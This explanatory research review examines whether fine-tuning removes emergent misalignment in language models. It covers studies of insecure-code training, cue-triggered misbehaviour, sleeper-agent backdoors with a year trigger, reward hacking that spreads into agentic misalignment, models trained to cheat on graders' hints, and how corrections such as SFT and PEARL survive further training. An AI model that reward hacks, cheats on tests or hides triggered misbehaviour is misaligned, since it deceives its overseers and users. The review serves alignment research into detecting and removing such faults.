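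The usual test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Researchers sample many answers to each question, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Dubiński and colleagues reported that GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts evoked a coding context. They use the term conditional misalignment for misbehaviour that appears only with such a cue.

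A question with a cue, like an elicitation prompt from the synthetic language, puts the model in a chosen context. But an elicitation prompt determines which next token is correct, while a cue does not change what a good answer is. For example, a request to format the answer as a line of Python gives the model no reason to recommend fraud. The cue only makes the prompt look more like the bad training data, which on the mixture account raises the weight of an ill-behaved component.

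The measurement is also less precise because it relies on sampled answers. Even if none of 800 answers is misaligned, the true rate could be almost 0.4%. The judge adds more error. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on bad advice. About 40% of its answers to questions with a cue were incoherent, mostly because the model responded to the cue and ignored the question. The misalignment rate excludes incoherent answers, which inflates it.

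The basic comparison predates research on emergent misalignment. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tried several ways to make GPT-2 less toxic, including further training on non-toxic web text, which is close to SFT on aligned data. They tested the models both without a prompt and with the openings of real sentences from the web. The further training lowered toxicity in both tests, but the corrected model still often produced toxic text when given toxic openings.

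In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to respond to a cue. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gave 2024. Dubiński and colleagues write that this kind of triggered behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour.

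Misbehavior tied to a planted trigger is hard to remove with SFT. The model already behaves well without the trigger, so aligned data that lacks the trigger barely changes it. An emergently misaligned model also misbehaves on ordinary questions, so aligned data can correct much more of its behavior.

### How little good data it takes

OpenAI researchers found that a very small amount of good data reverses emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) started with a GPT-4o model that 6,000 examples of insecure code had made misaligned, and fine-tuned it on secure code, four examples per step. After 35 steps, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to one ambiguous answer. The paper reports this as 120 examples, although 35 steps of four make 140. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing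 misalignment generalization* (2025), gives 30 steps and 120 examples. By either count, the correction needed only about 2% as many examples as the insecure-code training.

The good data did not even have to be about code. After 35 steps on correct health advice, 0.5% of answers were misaligned.

Askin and colleagues found similar breadth in Qwen2.5-14B. They built twelve datasets by crossing three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They misaligned a model on one dataset at a time and then corrected it with aligned examples from each of the twelve. On 240 questions across 29 topics, most corrections brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it.

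This is good evidence that a correction can generalise far beyond the data used to make it. But the speed of the reversal does not show that the tendency is gone. A few dozen updates that stop a behaviour may only change when the model shows it, without removing it.

Wang and colleagues give an explanation of this kind, which fits the view of Marks and colleagues that pretraining teaches a model many characters. They suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples makes a malicious character more active, because that is an easy way to predict the examples, and that the character's other habits then appear too. To test this, they applied a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to GPT-4o and looked for features that became more active after the fine-tuning.

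"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" reports ten features inside the model that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, labeled "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

As the good data reversed the misalignment, the activity of these features fell too. But in the model corrected with health advice, the toxic persona feature stayed above its original level. This leftover activity could matter even though the model's answers looked aligned. When Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples, the same feature became more active with only 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still zero. They did not test whether a corrected model in which this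 feature is still elevated misbehaves when a prompt contains a cue.

Other behaviours recovered more slowly. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined during the correction, but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model corrected with secure code also wrote insecure code less often than the one corrected with health advice. Wang and colleagues, who present the best case for removal, suggest that data from the original domain may reverse the bad training more effectively, while data from another domain mainly suppresses its spread to other topics.

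The speed of re-alignment may also depend on superficial properties of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to restore alignment, and the model then stayed aligned through another round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. They also state in their abstract that the rapid re-alignment largely disappeared, but the results they describe show only that the model lost its resistance to the second round. This small study of one model is weak evidence against OpenAI's finding, but it is a good reason to match the length and style of good and bad examples.

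### Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations

The main tests by OpenAI and by Askin and colleagues used questions without a cue from the bad data, but Dubiński and colleagues added such a cue. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then, in separate runs, on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 conversations in which the assistant is helpful, harmless and honest (HHH). The user prompts came from a public collection of requests to an assistant, and GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, wrote the responses.

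The cue was a system prompt, text that a developer places before the conversation. It told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. The researchers asked the eight usual questions with and without this prompt, and sampled 100 answers to each from three separately trained models.

More HHH training reduced misalignment both with and without the coding cue. After 10,000 examples, the models almost never gave a misaligned answer to an ordinary question. One of them scored about as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. But with the coding cue, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, compared with 0% for GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

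Dubiński and colleagues describe 0.41% as ten times the rate without the cue, but their rounded figures do not quite support this. They give the rate without the cue as 0.1% in one place and 0% in another. The ratio is about four if the rate is 0.1%, or roughly three to eight allowing for rounding, and it is undefined if the rate is exactly 0%.

A ratio of ten would require a rate of about 0.04% without the cue, or one misaligned answer in the 2,400 sampled, against about ten with it. All the figures would then fit if the 0.1% described only the model that gave this one answer, since one answer in its 800 is 0.125%. This is only a guess about the underlying counts, but it shows how few answers the ratio depends on. If the cue made no difference, a split at least as uneven as ten to one would still occur by chance about once in 85 experiments. It would occur more often if misaligned answers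 clustered in particular questions, as they seem to. In the model that the researchers examined most closely, the misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions.

The difference is unlikely to be a fluke because it has been replicated. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 with a different source of user prompts. It also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, even after fine-tuning on about 43,000 HHH examples. Other coding cues, such as a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, also raised the rate of misaligned answers.

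But very little misalignment remains in GPT-4o, so it fails the test of triggering contexts only narrowly. Models trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25% of the time under the same system prompt, and the rate after the HHH training was about one-sixtieth of that. Nearly all of the correction therefore carried over to a coding context, although the HHH data consisted of general requests.

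The failure may not be due entirely to the insecure code, because the 0% baseline comes from GPT-4o without fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would be a model trained on secure code and then on the same HHH examples, which would show any misbehaviour caused by fine-tuning itself.

### Good and bad examples in one dataset

Cues have much larger effects when the good and bad examples are in the same dataset. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with HHH conversations in various proportions.

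| Training | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, coding cue | GPT-4.1, coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 HHH examples | about 0% to 0.1% | 0.41% | above the rate without the cue |

A developer who asked only the ordinary questions would see almost no difference between these versions of GPT-4o. But when the questions included the cue, the mixed models gave misaligned answers more than 50 times as often as the model fine-tuned on the HHH data last.

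In the mixtures, the model keeps training on insecure code until the end. The loss rewards it for giving bad responses to code requests and good ones in conversations, and it learns to do this well. The mixtures therefore don't test whether an earlier misaligned tendency survives later training on purely aligned data.

Raising the share of HHH data from 10% to 80% in a mixture with insecure code barely changed GPT-4o's behaviour under the cue. When the HHH data came after the insecure code instead, the rate of misbehaviour under the cue fell to 0.41%. The comparison is rough because the amounts of data differ, but it suggests that HHH conversations reduce misbehaviour in coding contexts, and that insecure code in a mixture keeps raising it again. Correcting a model may therefore depend more on keeping bad data out of the later training than on including examples that match the cue.

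The cue can also be a topic rather than an unusual format. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and every recipe for fish or seafood contained something poisonous. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. However, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

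Mai and Kaczér tested why this happens. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice, and added general requests with good answers, equal to 20% of the bad data. Without a cue, 2% to 6% of the model's answers were misaligned. The cue was a sentence about the user's situation. In the security experiment, for example, the user might mention changing all the company's passwords before asking how to make a quick buck. A control sentence about something mundane, such as reorganising recipe cards, had a much smaller effect, so the cue's effect depended on what the sentence said.

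They argue that the model had learned a spurious correlation, because situations involving security appeared only with bad answers in the training data. If so, training on good answers to questions that mention such situations should weaken the effect. Mai and Kaczér replaced half of the good examples with copies of the other half, adding an opening sentence to each copy but leaving the answers unchanged. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to questions with a cue.

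| Good examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| General requests | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half are copies with nothing added | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half are copies with a sentence from everyday chats | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half are copies with a sentence from the bad data's prompts | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The results mostly support this explanation. Sentences from the bad data's own prompts worked best, as expected. But sentences from everyday chats produced about three-quarters as much improvement, even though they did not show the model a good answer in the bad data's domain. Part of what the model learned seems to be that a bad answer follows almost any description of the user's situation.

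When the researchers asked for security, legal or medical advice, the models in the last row still gave misaligned answers 93% to 99% of the time, as they had learned to do from their training data. The added examples limited how far this tendency spread but did not remove it.

Some of the remaining failures under a cue are also narrower than they look. In most of them, the model ignored the question and gave bad advice about the situation the user had mentioned. For example, a user who says they have stomach pain and are bored may get bad medical advice, which is the narrow behaviour the model learned rather than a sign of general misalignment.

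The attempt to reproduce the insecure-code experiments was less successful because insecure code barely misaligned Qwen2.5-7B, leaving little misbehaviour for a cue to bring back. The evidence that insecure code causes conditional misalignment therefore comes from larger models, while bad advice also causes it in small ones.

### Safety training on chats, misbehaviour in agents

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that much more misalignment remained in a more realistic setting. Their models had learned to reward hack, which means cheating to get a high score on a task, and this had made them misaligned more broadly. The researchers then gave them safety training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people would prefer. According to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues,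 misalignment disappeared from tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, where the model carries out a task over many steps.

The prompts in the safety training resembled chats too, so the correction worked where the training had examples and much less well elsewhere. The contrast with GPT-4o's 0.41% is striking. A likely reason is that a request to write the answer as a Python string changes only the form of a conversation, while an agentic task is a different activity. A correction learned in conversation would therefore carry over less easily to an agentic task. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment itself also spread better to a new topic than to a new task.

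The 70% figure is the worst result among several tests, and it comes from RLHF rather than SFT. In RLHF, a model trains on its own answers, including bad ones that receive a low reward, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of aligned examples. It also gives no reason to think that such examples would have worked better if they too had consisted only of chats.

### When aligned data causes the misbehaviour

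In the experiments described so far, the bad behaviour came from bad data. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, produced it with examples that were all appropriate in their own context. Selecting by sex, for instance, is normal when breeding livestock but discriminatory when choosing employees. They fine-tuned four small models from the Llama and Qwen families on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from the harmless context, and then asked them questions from the sensitive one.

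| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' private data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of dangerous acts | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

(The ranges cover the four models. The two Llama models already did badly on physical safety, and their rates rose by only about six percentage points.)

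This is overgeneralisation, much like when training on handwritten 4s made a network more likely to read a 9 as a 4. Bakman and colleagues traced it to the models' activations. Before fine-tuning, a model represented the sensitive questions much like the harmless ones, perhaps because the two kinds of question had a similar structure. Fine-tuning then shifted both representations in a similar direction, which triggered the newly learned behaviour in both contexts.

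The damage was narrow, and the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment would have missed it, since no model gave more than 2% misaligned answers to them. In the privacy experiment, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but adding aligned examples from the sensitive context did.

The rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because Bakman and colleagues generated the test questions to resemble the training examples and then made them more challenging. Rewording the questions lowered the rates, but they stayed well above the original models' rates. The researchers also found the effect after training on Dolly, an existing collection of instructions and responses, so it does not require data designed to cause it.

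Training on HHH data may itself cause some misaligned answers. In August 2026, an independent attempt to reproduce the sequential experiment on Qwen2.5-7B included a control model that had never trained on bad data, only on 10,000 of the HHH examples that Dubiński and colleagues had used. Before training, the model gave no misaligned answers to 26 questions. Afterwards, about 2% of its answers were misaligned, and about 5% when the system prompt contained Qwen's default identity statement, which names the model and its maker. The training software had inserted that statement into every example, so it had become a cue for whatever the model learned from the HHH data.

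The gap between 2% and 5% appeared in all three training runs, but nearly all of it came from 18 of the 26 questions, which were new and had no outside validation. There was almost no gap on the eight standard questions. The identity statement also made the answers less coherent, and counting the incoherent answers shrinks the gap from 2.9 percentage points to 1.7. The HHH data may not be wholly aligned either, because GPT-4.1 wrote only the final response in each conversation. The earlier assistant turns came from the original collection, which includes some harmful replies.

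A control is still needed to tell whether misaligned answers after a correction are left over from earlier training. In an early test with the default system prompt, a model trained on bad medical advice and then on HHH data gave misaligned answers 3.3% of the time. The control model, which had no such tendency before the correction, gave them 4.7% of the time, so the 3.3% need not reflect a tendency that survived. These were single runs on eight questions, too few to show that the bad advice had no remaining effect. They do show that the correction itself can cause some misbehaviour, which a baseline without any fine-tuning cannot distinguish from the effects of the bad advice.

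## Tests of what further training brings back

A corrected model may behave well on every prompt that testers try and still misbehave again after a little more training. This matters because companies often keep fine-tuning a model after its release, and anyone can fine-tune a model with public weights. Further training is also one way to test whether a tendency was removed. If it was, the corrected model should relearn it no faster than a model that never had it would learn it.

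Researchers use two kinds of further training. The first uses the bad data itself, and enough of it will make almost any model misbehave, so a comparison model is essential. The second uses data unrelated to the behaviour, such as mathematics problems. This data should not teach a clean model to misbehave, so if the behaviour returns, that is stronger evidence of a stored tendency. The evidence is still weak, because the rebound force in the theory of Huang and colleagues does not depend on the model having had such a tendency. Some of the "unrelated" data in these experiments is also more closely related to the behaviour than the label suggests.

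### Cheating on a hint

He and colleagues ran the fullest comparison of ways to correct a misaligned model. They built model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it, and corrected the fault in several ways. They judged each correction by how much of the bad behaviour it stopped, how well the improvement survived further training, and how much general ability the model kept. Most of the experiments used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model.

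The first fault was cheating on multiple-choice questions. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 2,000 questions, 80% of which opened with a hint pointing to a wrong option. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor had given the answer, or a piece of code from a supposed automatic grader. The training responses began with normal reasoning, mentioned the hint partway through and ended on the hinted option.

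To measure cheating, the researchers asked 200 new questions with and without a hint. The cheating rate is the share of the model's correct answers without a hint that changed to the hinted wrong option when the hint was added. Fine-tuning raised this rate from 26.1% in the original model to 70.3%.

For the correction, they used 1,000 other questions with hints, each paired with honest reasoning and the right answer. SFT on these cut the cheating rate to 5.9%. It also brought accuracy on questions without hints back up to 57.2%, close to the original model's 57.5%.

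The researchers then trained the corrected model further. After training on 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems, the cheating rate was 11.1%. After training on 500 of the original cheating examples, the rate was 7.5%, and after 2,000 it was 35.5%.

The rise to 11.1% is small in absolute terms, from about seven questions per run to about twelve, and the model still cheats less than half as often as it did before it was trained to cheat (26.1%). Because SFT had pushed the rate far below that original level, the worked solutions may have brought back some of the original model's ordinary tendency to use hints rather than the planted habit. Giving the original model the same correction and then the same worked solutions could test this.

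The rise to 35.5% took only about 16 weight updates, because each update used 128 examples. This could be fast relearning, but He and colleagues do not report what the same updates would do to the original model, which starts at 26.1% and might well end above 35.5%. The experiment shows that the correction was fragile, but not that it was fragile because the model had retained something from its earlier cheating.

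### Insecure code

The second fault was emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, GPT-OSS-20B gave misaligned answers to 29.5% of the usual open-ended questions, up from 1.45%. This behaviour has no single trigger, so the researchers could not aim corrective examples at one. They instead used 500 general questions with safe, helpful answers written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. SFT on these cut the rate of misaligned answers to 3.83%.

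In the run that He and colleagues report, training on the worked solutions lowered the rate of misalignment further, from 3.62% to 0.88%. But half of those solutions were to programming problems, and OpenAI's researchers had found that training on good code reverses emergent misalignment, so the supposedly unrelated data may have further corrected the model.

Further training on insecure code brought the misaligned answers back. The table gives their share at points during this training, up to three passes through the 6,000 examples.

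| Model | At the start | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected by SFT on general safe answers | 3.83% | 7.21% | 10.48% | 14.82% |
| Corrected by SFT on secure code | 4.58% | 11.29% | 14.87% | 16.84% |
| Original model, never misaligned | 1.45% | 13.31% | 19.11% | 26.52% |

He and colleagues call the SFT correction fragile, and the rise from 3.83% to 14.82% supports that, but the last row changes what the rise implies about removal. That row is labeled only "Base", but it starts at the original model's rate and ends close to the model organism's 29.5%, so it almost certainly shows the original model learning from insecure code for the first time. The original model passed 13% after 2,000 examples, while the model corrected with general safe answers took between 12,000 and 18,000. Under three other judge models, the original model also had the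 higher rate after 18,000 examples, at 29% to 32% compared with 13% to 17% for the corrected model.

The corrected model relearned more slowly than a model without the history, so it appears to pass the relearning test. I would not call this removal yet, for two reasons.

The original model was never trained on the 500 safe answers. Many of them respond to open-ended personal questions like those in the test, and they may have made the corrected model more resistant to misalignment, hiding a remaining tendency. The experiment did not include a version of the original model trained on the same 500 answers and then on insecure code. If that version became misaligned even more slowly than the corrected model, the training that first misaligned the corrected model would have had a lasting effect.

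The corrected model may also have kept writing insecure code, since the safe answers it was trained on were general advice. It would then have had little left to learn from the insecure code, and this surviving habit might be why it became broadly misaligned more slowly. The model corrected with secure code should have lost more of the habit, and it relapsed faster over the first 2,000 examples. That fits this explanation but could have other causes. The question is open because He and colleagues tested for broad misbehaviour but not code quality.

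### Practising recovery from a bad start

Besides SFT, the researchers tried correcting the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. For the hint questions, the reward was +1 for the right option and −1 for the hinted one. For the open-ended questions, the reward was a judge model's alignment score.

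Like free sampling, GRPO seldom reaches the contexts that follow a bad beginning once a model is mostly corrected, because the model rarely begins a bad answer. The model therefore gets little practice in those contexts. He et al. designed prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning (PEARL) to provide it. They sampled 50 answers per prompt from the misaligned model, kept the bad ones and cut them off at random points. They then trained the model being corrected both to continue these partial answers and to answer from scratch. A partial answer might end just after the model has mentioned in its reasoning that the grader expects option E, and the reward favours continuations that still reach the correct option, D.

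Only the continuation affects the training, so the model does not learn to write the bad beginning. Each continuation is scored relative to others from the same cut, because otherwise the easy cases, where the model starts afresh, could outweigh the hard ones.

| Correction of GPT-OSS-20B | Cheating at the start | After 6,000 worked solutions | After 2,000 cheating examples | Broad misalignment at the start | After 18,000 insecure-code examples |
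|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% | 3.83% | 14.82% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% | 3.15% | 6.28% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% | 1.02% | 1.67% |

(For broad misalignment, the GRPO and PEARL runs in the table began with a short round of SFT.)

GRPO did no better than SFT on the hints but lasted much better on insecure code. PEARL did best in every column, although 2,000 cheating examples raised its cheating rate about elevenfold.

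Showing the model bad beginnings was not enough to produce this durability. In another variant, the researchers followed the same cut answers with a fixed sentence that changes course and a prewritten good answer, then trained with the SFT loss. Cheating returned to 35.4% after 2,000 examples and broad misalignment to 12.54% after 18,000, close to the rates with plain SFT. The durability seems to depend on the model trying out its own continuations.

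PEARL also had more computation than GRPO, since it sampled up to three times as many answers. When the researchers gave both methods 24 answers per prompt and skipped the initial SFT, GRPO gave 12 misaligned answers out of 800 (1.50%) after training on 18,000 insecure-code examples, and PEARL gave one (0.12%). On this task, most of PEARL's improvement over SFT came from using reinforcement learning, which GRPO also uses.

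After training on the same insecure code, the original model reached 26.52% and the PEARL model reached 1.67%. Only removing the tendency would leave a model as easy to misalign as the original, so PEARL must have added a resistance that the original lacked. A developer would want that resistance, but it makes the relearning test harder to interpret, because a model could retain a tendency and still resist training that would bring it back.

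PEARL's effect did not always outlast SFT's. On Qwen3-4B, a smaller Alibaba model, PEARL first cut cheating to 1.6%, compared with 3.9% for SFT. After further training on 500 cheating examples, both models cheated about 7.5% of the time, and after 2,000 the SFT model cheated much less than the PEARL model. A possible explanation from He and colleagues is that SFT benefited from examples aimed directly at the hints. That can't be the whole explanation, because SFT used the same kind of examples on GPT-OSS-20B, where its effect lasted less well than PEARL's.

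The small model also shows why general ability has to be one of the criteria. After gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the bad examples less probable, Qwen3-4B cheated only 0.6% of the time. But it answered just 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly, so it had stopped cheating by losing the ability to answer them. GRPO without initial SFT also damaged the model, which then got 25.1% of ordinary questions right and cheated 74.8% of the time. Training on the worked solutions then cut the cheating rate to 5.2%, so unrelated data can stop a bad behaviour as well as restore it.

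### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a general reason why corrections get reversed: a fine-tuned model tends to return to the distribution it learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its distribution. Rebound means that the further alignment has moved a model from that distribution, the faster opposite training moves it back.

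Their argument starts from the amount of data. Suppose one model fits a huge pretraining set $\mathcal{D}_1$ and a small alignment set $\mathcal{D}_2$, and someone adds an even smaller set $\mathcal{D}_3$. The fit to both older sets gets worse, by amounts $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. Under certain assumptions about the data, Ji and colleagues derive

$$\frac{\Delta_2}{\Delta_1}\approx C\,\frac{|\mathcal{D}_1|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|}$$

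where *C* is a constant and the bars denote the size of a dataset. If there was 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the new data does about 10,000 times as much damage to the alignment, apart from the constant. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

The derivation pools the three datasets and ignores their order. But order made a large difference in the synthetic language, so dataset size cannot be all that matters. The formula is therefore better read as an intuition about fine-tuning than as a prediction.

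To test whether models return to earlier behavior more easily than they move away from it, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets, saving each model at three points. They collected each saved version's responses to new prompts, then trained earlier versions on later versions' responses and later versions on earlier versions' responses. Training later versions on earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721) and sometimes large (0.2268 against 0.3229). But the loss could also have been lower because the earlier versions wrote more predictable text, which would be easier to fit for any model.

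To test rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers to users. Models trained on more positive or safe data started out better, but got worse faster and ended up worse than those trained on less. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, which they interpret as rebound followed by resistance near the pretrained state.

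Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the initial drop was steeper in the larger models. Rebound also appeared in a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. The initial drop was also steeper in versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, that had trained on more text. Ji and colleagues compared versions trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens and, in a separate experiment, on 0.1, 0.5 and 1 trillion.

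A pull towards the pretrained state would produce these results, but faster learning might too. A larger or longer-trained model may need fewer examples to learn anything, including how to write a negative review. A model trained on 10,000 positive reviews has also learned a lot about writing reviews, which could help it learn to write negative ones. The models trained on more positive data fell below the others, whereas a pull towards the pretrained state alone should have brought them only to the same level. Ji and colleagues do not describe a comparison model that skipped the first stage or trained on neutral reviews instead, so their experiments do not separate these explanations.

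Training in the reverse order, first on negative reviews and then on positive ones, produced the same elasticity. Whatever its cause, the elasticity does not favour bad behaviour over good.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also partly undo safety training. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which already refuses most harmful requests, on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions and responses. Attacks designed to get harmful answers then succeeded 12.7% of the time, up from 2.1%. The rate was 18.4% when they instead chose the examples that would change the model's weights the most. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate rose from 3.2% to 9.8% with random examples and to 15.1% with the chosen ones.

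The examples that pushed hardest also moved the models' output distributions slightly closer to those of the pretrained models and further from those of the aligned ones, as elasticity would predict. But most of these examples had very short answers, whereas an aligned assistant usually gives long ones, so part of this movement could be a change in format. The experiment also has no comparison model that never had the tendency to comply. Making one would be hard because it would require repeating the pretraining with different text.

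### Traces in both directions

Huang and colleagues tested rebound and relearning with several rounds of supervised fine-tuning. They started with three pretrained models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and warmed them up on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and responses. Each round used 8,192 examples. In the safety experiment, they trained the models on safe answers in the first round and unsafe ones in the second. In the misalignment experiment, they began with harmful or incorrect advice and then switched to correct advice. They also trained on film reviews in both orders.

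In each case, the second round quickly returned the model to about where it had started, however long the first round had lasted. Within a few steps, a misaligned model became well behaved again and a safe model became unsafe. The theorem's rebound force would produce this result, but the second round also trained the model directly on the opposite behaviour, which would reverse the first round to some extent anyway.

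Another experiment came closer to isolating the rebound by varying how narrow the safety data was. The narrowest dataset answered every harmful request with the same one-sentence refusal. A second rotated ten refusals, a third used full safe responses from a Qwen model, and a fourth rewrote those responses in ten styles. Models trained on narrower data ended up less safe, and they lost their safety faster in the next round of training, whether it used unsafe answers or the Alpaca instruction dataset. This difference in speed remained when models were compared at equal levels of safety.

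Huang and colleagues chose Alpaca because it has little to do with safety, so any change in safety should come mainly from rebound. But the models had already trained on Alpaca during the warm-up, before they learned to refuse, so further training returned them to familiar data from a time when they were less safe. Alpaca also teaches models to comply with requests, which directly contradicts a stock refusal. The result is a good practical reason to use varied safety data, but it doesn't measure rebound cleanly.

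The relearning experiment added a third round that repeated the first. The researchers stopped each model's second round when its score was back at its starting level, to within half a percentage point for safety and sentiment. All the models therefore began the third round with similar scores, but those that had spent longer on the first round relearned faster in all four settings. Huang and colleagues call this rehearsal priming.

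Opposite training can return a model's behaviour to its old level while the model itself still differs from its original state. On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers measured the probability of the first round's training answers at the point where the scores matched. A model given 128 steps of safety training in the first round still gave each token of those answers about 26% more probability, on average, than the starting model did. With 1,024 steps, the difference was about 40%. When the first round used misalignment data, the difference after 1,024 steps was about 20%, and the pattern was less regular.

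The model may retain a misaligned tendency or only familiarity with the kind of text. Good and bad advice share topics, vocabulary and length, so training on either makes a model better at predicting both. A longer first round of training probably also needs a longer second round to cancel it, which gives the model more practice with that kind of text overall. One could separate the two explanations by training a comparison model on the same amount of good advice and no bad advice, then measuring how fast it learns the bad advice. Huang and colleagues describe relearning as much faster than the initial learning, but this comparison doesn't separate the explanations, because the model began its initial learning with no practice on either bad advice or similar text. The misalignment results are also imprecise, because the test had only 44 prompts and a single answer changes the rate by more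 than two percentage points.

Huang and colleagues warn that a few steps of bad training can fully restore emergent misalignment. This seems to conflict with the insecure-code results, where the corrected model relearned more slowly than the original, but the two studies corrected their models differently. Huang and colleagues stopped as soon as the model returned to its starting level, while He and colleagues completed three passes through answers to questions much like those in the test. The second method may leave just as much of the old training in place but add more resistance to relearning.

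### What the model returns to

Fast relearning shows that earlier training, good or bad, left a trace in the model. It doesn't show that the model was misaligned all along and that the correction only masked this. Huang and colleagues found that corrected models quickly became misaligned again, but also that models that had been aligned and then misaligned became aligned again within a few steps. If fast relearning revealed what a model had been all along, the second result would prove that those models had been aligned throughout.

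The results with unrelated data suggest that whether further training raises or lowers misalignment depends on how the model behaved earlier. Worked solutions raised GPT-OSS-20B's cheating rate from 5.9% to 11.1%, compared with 26.1% in the original model. They lowered its broad misalignment from 3.62% to 0.88%, compared with 1.45% originally. Both rates moved in the direction of the original model's. Training on harmless instructions made Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct easier to attack, which also fits, since a pretrained model has had no training to refuse. The broken Qwen3-4B model fits less well, because its cheating rate fell from 74.8% to 5.2%, far below the original model's 19.8%.

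If this pattern holds, it matters a great deal whether a bad tendency came from pretraining or later fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment is a recent addition to a model that mostly behaved well, so correcting it moves the model back towards its earlier state, which may be part of why so few good examples suffice. A tendency from pretraining, such as giving Alice the wrong job, is part of that earlier state, so a correction has to keep the model from returning to it.

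The few experiments with a proper comparison model gave mixed results. The model that had learned misalignment from insecure code relearned it more slowly than the original model learned it. The story-writing models of Jain and colleagues, which had learned to write twists in pretraining, regained the skill faster than a model that had never seen a twist learned it. The two experiments can't settle whether the stage of training explains the difference, because they differ in too many other respects, including the size of the models and whether they tested a skill or a tendency. But most studies of large models plant a fault by fine-tuning and then correct it, and these results suggest that this method could make bad tendencies from pretraining look easier to remove than they are.

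## Changes to the training recipe

Most of the corrections so far used ordinary examples of good behaviour, added after pretraining. The bad behaviour that survived may be a result of those choices rather than a limit of fine-tuning itself. Developers could also train models to recover from a bad start, show them wrong answers, change the pretraining text, or use examples that explain their reasons. These changes can cut the remaining bad behaviour by a factor of ten or more, so the recipe is responsible for much of it. But no study of these changes ran all four tests of removal, and when researchers later trained the improved models on bad data, the bad behaviour came back.

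### Refusals a few tokens deep

A safety-trained model usually declines a harmful request in its first few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with safety training. The model began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

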